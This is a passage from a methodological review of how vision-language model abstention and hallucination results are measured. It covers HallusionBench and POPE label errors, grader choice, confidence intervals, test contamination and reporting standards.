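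The results also depended heavily on whether the scans came from healthy volunteers or patients. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong on only 16.3% of slices from healthy volunteers, so it would have met a 20% error limit on them without deferring any. But it detected just 4.2% of the abnormal slices from patients, so a test on healthy people alone would have favoured a model that almost never reports a tumour.

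Sabbaghziarani and colleagues did not measure the clinician's errors, so the accuracy of the combined system is unknown. If the clinician were right on 95% of slices of every kind, and Gemma kept 24.4% of slices at 10% risk and passed the rest to the clinician, combined accuracy would be 93.8%. The model would save the clinician some time, but accuracy would be lower than if the clinician read every slice.

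Other systems can also pass questions to a vision-language model. In *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (2026), fixed rules screen food labels and pass some unresolved cases to the model. This resolved eight more products without adding a false warning or missing a necessary one. The model read nutrition figures less reliably than other information, so the study recommends against letting it make the final decision alone.

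### What a second look can do on HallusionBench

Xu and colleagues did not test their method on HallusionBench, so any account of its likely effects there is partly inference. Zooming should help when the model has missed a small edit, such as a changed digit in π. It may do little when the answer depends on the whole picture, such as which of two lines is longer, because a crop that shows only one line doesn't allow a comparison.

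There is direct evidence that zooming also does not remove a model's prior belief about a known illusion. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave Gemini Flash models tools for drawing lines on altered illusions and cropping them. One illusion normally makes straight lines look bent, but in the altered version the lines really were bent. The model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place and cropped the image to show both lines, yet it still often reported that the bent line was straight. Wang and Wang describe this from the models' transcripts and don't say how often it happened.

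*Seeing What Is Actually There* measured the effect of crops and zoomed views on images edited to contradict expectations. Cropping raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and zooming raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8, both from about 47%. For six open models, the better of the two views changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. These results may be optimistic because the researchers centred each view on the edited feature, which a deployed model would have to find by itself.

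Returning to the image can also mislead a model. *RECAP* (2026) presents a training method that makes models revisit the image while they reason. On HallusionBench questions that need only a short answer, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. On a few questions with a prominent but irrelevant object, the trained model sometimes focused on that object and gave a confident wrong answer.

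The mirror method would not help with the benchmark's "same size" questions either, because two equal circles are still equal in a mirror. It might help when a question asks whether the left line is longer than the right one, but Xu and colleagues tested it only on positions.

A larger problem is that most of these systems look again or defer only when confidence is low, so they would do neither when a model confidently repeats the textbook answer to an altered illusion. BCEA might catch some of these answers because its score depends on how much the image matters, but it could also flag a correct answer that the model already knew.

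If the system passes such a question on, the helper may make the same mistake. In the illusion tests by Vo and colleagues, four of five models did well on the original illusions and poorly on the altered versions, so passing questions among those four would probably fix few errors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did the opposite, scoring 42.7% on the originals and 65.9% on the altered versions, but it was barely better than chance overall. People can fall for illusions too, so an evaluator should measure a human helper's accuracy on these images and state whether the person could use a ruler.

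## Checking what a reported result shows

A paper may report that abstention made a model more reliable even though the gain came from wrong labels, a lenient grader or chance. Readers can check for most of these problems using the published figures.

### Wrong labels

An answer counts as an error when it disagrees with the label, so a correct answer to a mislabelled question raises the measured risk. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the questions on all 500 POPE photographs. Of the questions originally labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled "no". Many wrong "yes" labels involved lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle.

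A re-evaluation of POPE corrected the labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. POPE's main score, F1, combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds.

| Model | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
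| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

Correcting the labels cut Ovis2-4B's misses from 206 to 56, since most of the objects it had apparently missed were labeling errors. With few misses left, the ranking depended on false "yes" answers, of which InternVL2.5-26B gave 215 and Ovis2-4B gave 84. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already corrected some POPE labels and removed questions that even people found ambiguous.

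By these counts, 5.5% of POPE's labels are wrong, so a model that answered everything correctly would appear to have a risk of about 5.5%. About 9% of its "no" answers would be marked wrong, compared with about 2% of its "yes" answers. A selector trained on these labels could therefore learn to assign too little confidence to correct "no" answers.

Label errors matter most at low risk. Let *e* be the true risk on yes/no questions and *m* the share of wrong labels. If label errors are unrelated to the model's answers and confidence, then

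measured risk = *e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*m*

Suppose 2% of the labels for HallusionBench's 951 image questions (19 labels) were wrong. A true risk of 20% would appear as 21.2%, which hardly matters. But a true risk of 0.5% would appear as 2.5%, so a system well within a 1% limit would appear to exceed it at almost any coverage. A confidence threshold could avoid this only if the model were less confident on the mislabelled questions.

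As models improve, their remaining errors are more likely to be label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. Labels were wrong for 11.1% of all images, but for 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what someone building a hard test wants.

Correcting many wrong labels may not change a ranking much. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a model had misclassified, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label. Scoring models against the corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point and moved no model in the top ten by more than two places.

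Nobody seems to have published a human audit of HallusionBench's labels. The closest study is *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026), which uses the saved answers of three models to find suspicious questions, such as those where all three choose the same "wrong" option. On MMStar, this method flagged 134 of 1,500 questions for people to check.

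Agreement between models is weak evidence of a wrong label, because models share mistakes. When two of the three models were both wrong on MMStar, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% expected by chance. Agreement is even weaker evidence on yes/no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same. Degtiarev and colleagues ran their audit on HallusionBench's 951 image questions and concluded that the audit was not suited to the yes/no format.

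A reader should therefore look for a human check of the questions, and for results recalculated on those that passed. *MoGround* (2026), which tests whether irrelevant text or images distract a model, provides both. Two annotators checked 250 items and 6.4% failed, a rate similar to the smallest effects the study reports. On the verified image questions, three of the reported rates rose and four fell, but none changed by more than 1.7 points, so the faulty items had not produced the result.

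An evaluator with little time should inspect the most confident answers marked wrong, plus a random sample of those marked right. Checking only the answers marked wrong can lower the measured risk but never raise it.

### Graders that disagree

When a language model does the grading, a method's measured benefit can depend on the choice of grader. Ahmed and colleagues compared their two graders for TIDE with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The caption-based grader scored 0.63, and the one that read only the reply scored 0.47.

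Before training, the models' mirage rates were 45 to 88% with the first grader and 70 to 98% with the second. After training, the rates were at most 19% and nearly the same with both graders. The improvement is large with either grader, but it looks larger with the second, weaker one.

The grader's definition of abstention can matter even more. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a rule that blocks answers when the image seems unrelated to the question. For Aya-Vision-8B, the rule rejected 6.0% of valid images, but the false abstention rate from the caption-based grader was 81.9%, because the grader also counted replies that passed the rule but that it classified as not answering the question. A false abstention rate far above the share of questions a rule blocks suggests that the grader is counting such replies.

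Benchmarks also differ in the credit they give for abstaining. *ReactBench* (2026) removes an object from a picture and then asks about it, and some of its grading instructions count "cannot determine" as correct. HallusionBench's official rules give the same reply no credit when there is an image. A model that starts abstaining more often could therefore score higher on ReactBench and lower on HallusionBench with no change in how accurately it processes images.

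Sometimes a grader grades replies incorrectly for only one of the models in a comparison. Degtiarev and colleagues graded the same MMStar replies with GPT-4o mini and with a program that looks for an option letter. The two methods gave different results for 229 replies, all from GPT-5 nano, which often answered in ordinary sentences. On HallusionBench, the letter program classified every reply as an abstention because "yes" and "no" are not option letters.

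A worse fault in their own software once copied answers from the answer key into the models' replies. This cut the number of suspicious MMStar questions from 134 to 12 until they found it. An implausible abstention rate or a sudden drop in errors is a good reason to read some of the raw replies.

The grader's version also matters, because the name "GPT-4" has covered several models. Guan and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader in 2023, and *When Looking Is Not Enough* used the GPT-4 API in 2026. *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) instead converts HallusionBench to yes/no judgments, which leaves no separate label for an uncertain reply.

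Suppose a system gives 760 answers and 76 are wrong, a risk of 10%. If a new version of the grader grades 15 of those answers (2%) differently, the measured risk could be from 8% to 12%. Comparing an old score with a new one therefore requires using the same grader version for both, which is easy if the researchers saved the answers.

### How much 951 questions can show

Suppose a system answers 80% of HallusionBench's 951 image questions, which is 761, and gets 10% of them wrong. If the questions are independent, the 95% interval extends on either side by

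1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 761) = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. But an original image and its edits form a set of related questions, and there are at most 165 such sets. Let *m* be the average number of answered questions in a set, and let ρ be the correlation between errors in the same set (0 if they are independent, and 1 if the system always gets a whole set right or wrong). The interval then widens by a factor of about

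√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 761 answers spread evenly over 165 sets, *m* is 4.6. If ρ is 0.3, which is only an assumption, the interval extends about 3.1 points either way. If the system instead withholds whole sets, the remaining sets keep an average of 5.8 questions each, and the interval extends about 3.3 points either way. The true risk could then plausibly be between 7% and 13%.

A low measured risk is even less certain when the system answers few questions. If it answers 190 questions and gets 2 wrong, its measured risk is about 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.8%, even if the questions are unrelated.

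Comparing two systems on the same questions is more precise because both face the same hard items. The evaluator can resample whole sets at random, recalculate the difference each time and take the middle 95% of the results as an interval. For TIDE, Ahmed and colleagues found a 0.5-point gain in HallusionBench accuracy, with an interval from −3.0 to +4.3. Reporting only the 0.5 would have made TIDE look slightly helpful, although the interval also includes losses in accuracy.

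A confidence interval calculated over questions doesn't include variation between training runs. TIDE's false abstention rate on one model varied about sevenfold across random seeds, and seven of the ten base models had only one run. A claim about a training method is much stronger if it holds for several seeds.

### Whether the model has seen the test

HallusionBench's questions and answers have been public since 2023, so developers may have included them in training data, deliberately or not. No published study seems to show directly whether a current model has seen them. The available evidence is about other benchmarks or is averaged over many benchmarks.

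*FineVision* (2025) compared four open training collections with the images in 66 public benchmarks. Between 1.02% and 3.05% of the training images closely matched a test image. Removing the matches and retraining a small model lowered its average score by 1.6 to 3.7 points. Some of that drop may come from losing useful training images.

Other collections contain far less overlap. *Bee* (2025), which describes another open training set, found 29 overlaps between that set and 66,682 test items. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) found more signs of leakage for ScienceQA, an older benchmark, than for the newer MMStar. This is some reason for concern about a benchmark from 2023, but weak evidence about any one model.

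Image matching would also be unreliable for HallusionBench. *FineVision*'s method sometimes treated charts with the same template but different numbers as duplicates. Many HallusionBench edits change only a few characters, so a match might not show whether the training data contained the original, the edited version or both.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5's performance fell sharply on inverted illusions, which shows that it recalls famous illusions. But the famous illusions appear in many books and websites, so GPT-5 could have learned them without seeing HallusionBench.

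Memorised answers would make confidence scores look better than they are. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 200 of the 951 image questions and gives them very high confidence. At a certain threshold, it also answers 200 questions it has not seen and gets 20 of them wrong. The evaluator measures 42% coverage at 5% risk, but on new images the same threshold would give a risk of 10%.

A model that has memorised only the original images may repeat its answers to them on the edited versions with high confidence, which lowers coverage at any strict risk limit. A large gap in risk between original and edited images at the same threshold is therefore a warning sign of memorisation, although ordinary knowledge of a famous figure can also cause it.

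Rewording a question may not reveal that an answer was memorised. GPT-5 gave logically consistent answers to 92.3% of Sun and colleagues' paired "same?" and "different?" questions, but in 31.1% of all pairs, both answers were wrong. An agreement score would count those wrong answers as reliable.

Changing the image is a better test. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions, then altered the questions. The contaminated models' scores fell by up to 45.58%, while clean models did about as well as before. An evaluator could make new edits of the kinds HallusionBench uses, keep them private, and check whether risk at the chosen threshold stays the same. Removing questions that models can answer without the image, as Asadi and colleagues propose, would not catch a model that has memorised the image and the answer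 together.

Researchers can also overuse a test set by looking at it while they develop a method. Ahmed and colleagues disclosed that they had inspected 712 of their 1,000 test questions during earlier work, so they reported results separately for the other 288. The mirage rate still fell for every model on those questions. This check, which few papers offer, makes the paper's main result more believable.

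### What a report should include

Gu and colleagues ask that reports on selective prediction include separate forced-answer scores, comparisons at stated coverage, and an account of the questions the system rejected. The forced-answer score shows whether the answers themselves improved, and the account of rejections shows how many correct answers users lost.

They also specify that a system that runs out of computing budget should record an abstention, not a "no". This matters on yes/no benchmarks, where a default "no" would often count as correct.

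HalluPrism, by Prakash and colleagues, follows these rules fairly well. It gives each model's accuracy on all questions and compares confidence scores at the same 60% coverage. A reader can work out from those figures how many of the withheld answers were right.

TIDE does well on the second and third rules. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with thresholds at equal rates of false abstention and reported how many of the HallusionBench questions it declined had an image. The first rule is harder to follow for a model trained to decline, because the model may still decline when told to answer. When TIDE was told to answer directly, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose only from 13.9% to 15.6%, so it still declined most questions about them. An evaluator who can read the token probabilities could get a true forced-answer score by comparing only those for "yes" and "no".

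VLM-DeflectionBench, by Moratelli and colleagues, reports rejections well, giving the shares of right, declined and wrong answers for each kind of evidence. But it compares models without matching their coverage, which breaks the second rule.

The account of rejections should also separate unreadable replies from abstentions. In the MMStar audit, the program that reads answer letters could not read 10.3% of GPT-5 nano's replies when the image was present and 67.5% when it was missing. Many of the unreadable replies without the image were probably refusals, but those with the image were mostly answers written as ordinary sentences. Counting both groups as abstentions would make the model seem more cautious than it was.

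### Whether the result applies to other tasks

The main argument for HallusionBench is that its control pairs reveal reliance on prior belief, which ordinary accuracy can miss. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for multimodal models, calls it a critical negative control for this reason. The survey adds that yes/no answers are easier to grade than free text, and that paired images let researchers test consistency.

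There is also good evidence that models' mistakes on edited images can predict their mistakes on unedited ones. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erased objects from photographs but left the surroundings that suggest them, then asked models whether the objects were there. They subtracted each model's error on a control question to measure how strongly the surroundings misled it. This measure predicted which models would hallucinate on ordinary photographs, even after they accounted for a general tendency to say "yes".

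A similar measure for misleading text predicted which of nine other models would fail when someone put a sticker with the wrong word on an object, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical order). But across 18 models, reliance on surroundings poorly predicted reliance on text. A model that resists familiar illusions could therefore still be misled by a false caption printed on a picture.

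Even two sets of yes/no questions about objects can rank models differently. Mohammad and Younis found almost no relation between models' error on random objects and their hallucination rate on absent objects that the scene suggested. They then built test sets in which most questions were about such objects. On these sets, the model with the lowest POPE error was 3 to 21 points worse than the best model, depending on the source of the photographs. Choosing a model by its confidence didn't solve the problem, because models misled by the scene often stayed confident.

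HallusionBench covers only some of the ways a vision-language model can fail. Sun and colleagues count 15 different illusions in its illusion questions. Its charts and maps are closer to everyday documents, but they were chosen or edited to mislead. The risk measured on it is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate on a company's ordinary invoices, where misleading items are probably much rarer and blurred scans more common.

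A yes/no benchmark doesn't test whether a system can find and remove only the false part of an open-ended description. *HalluWord* (2026) collects 9,000 replies from six models and marks hallucinations word by word, because one reply can mix correct statements with invented details. Withholding the whole reply would remove both.

Answer format also affects how well models and confidence scores perform. *DatBench* (2026) converted multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones and found that measured ability fell by up to 35%. Seifi and colleagues' results for token entropy on long answers suggest that a confidence score that works on HallusionBench may be almost useless for image descriptions.

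Medical images need their own test even when the answer is yes or no. In the brain-scan study by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, a model that missed almost every abnormality in patients would have looked like the better choice based on results from healthy volunteers. A score on illusions and charts is no basis for setting a clinical threshold, since the mix of people scanned changed the result that much within one task.

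HallusionBench can also miss a real improvement. TIDE did not raise HallusionBench scores, but it reduced mirages even in subject areas left out of training. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of ten areas in turn, including documents, pathology slides and chest X-rays. The most mirages remained in the X-ray questions, where the wrong image looks most like the right one. A hospital worried about mixed-up files would learn more from testing a model with other patients' X-rays than from either HallusionBench result.
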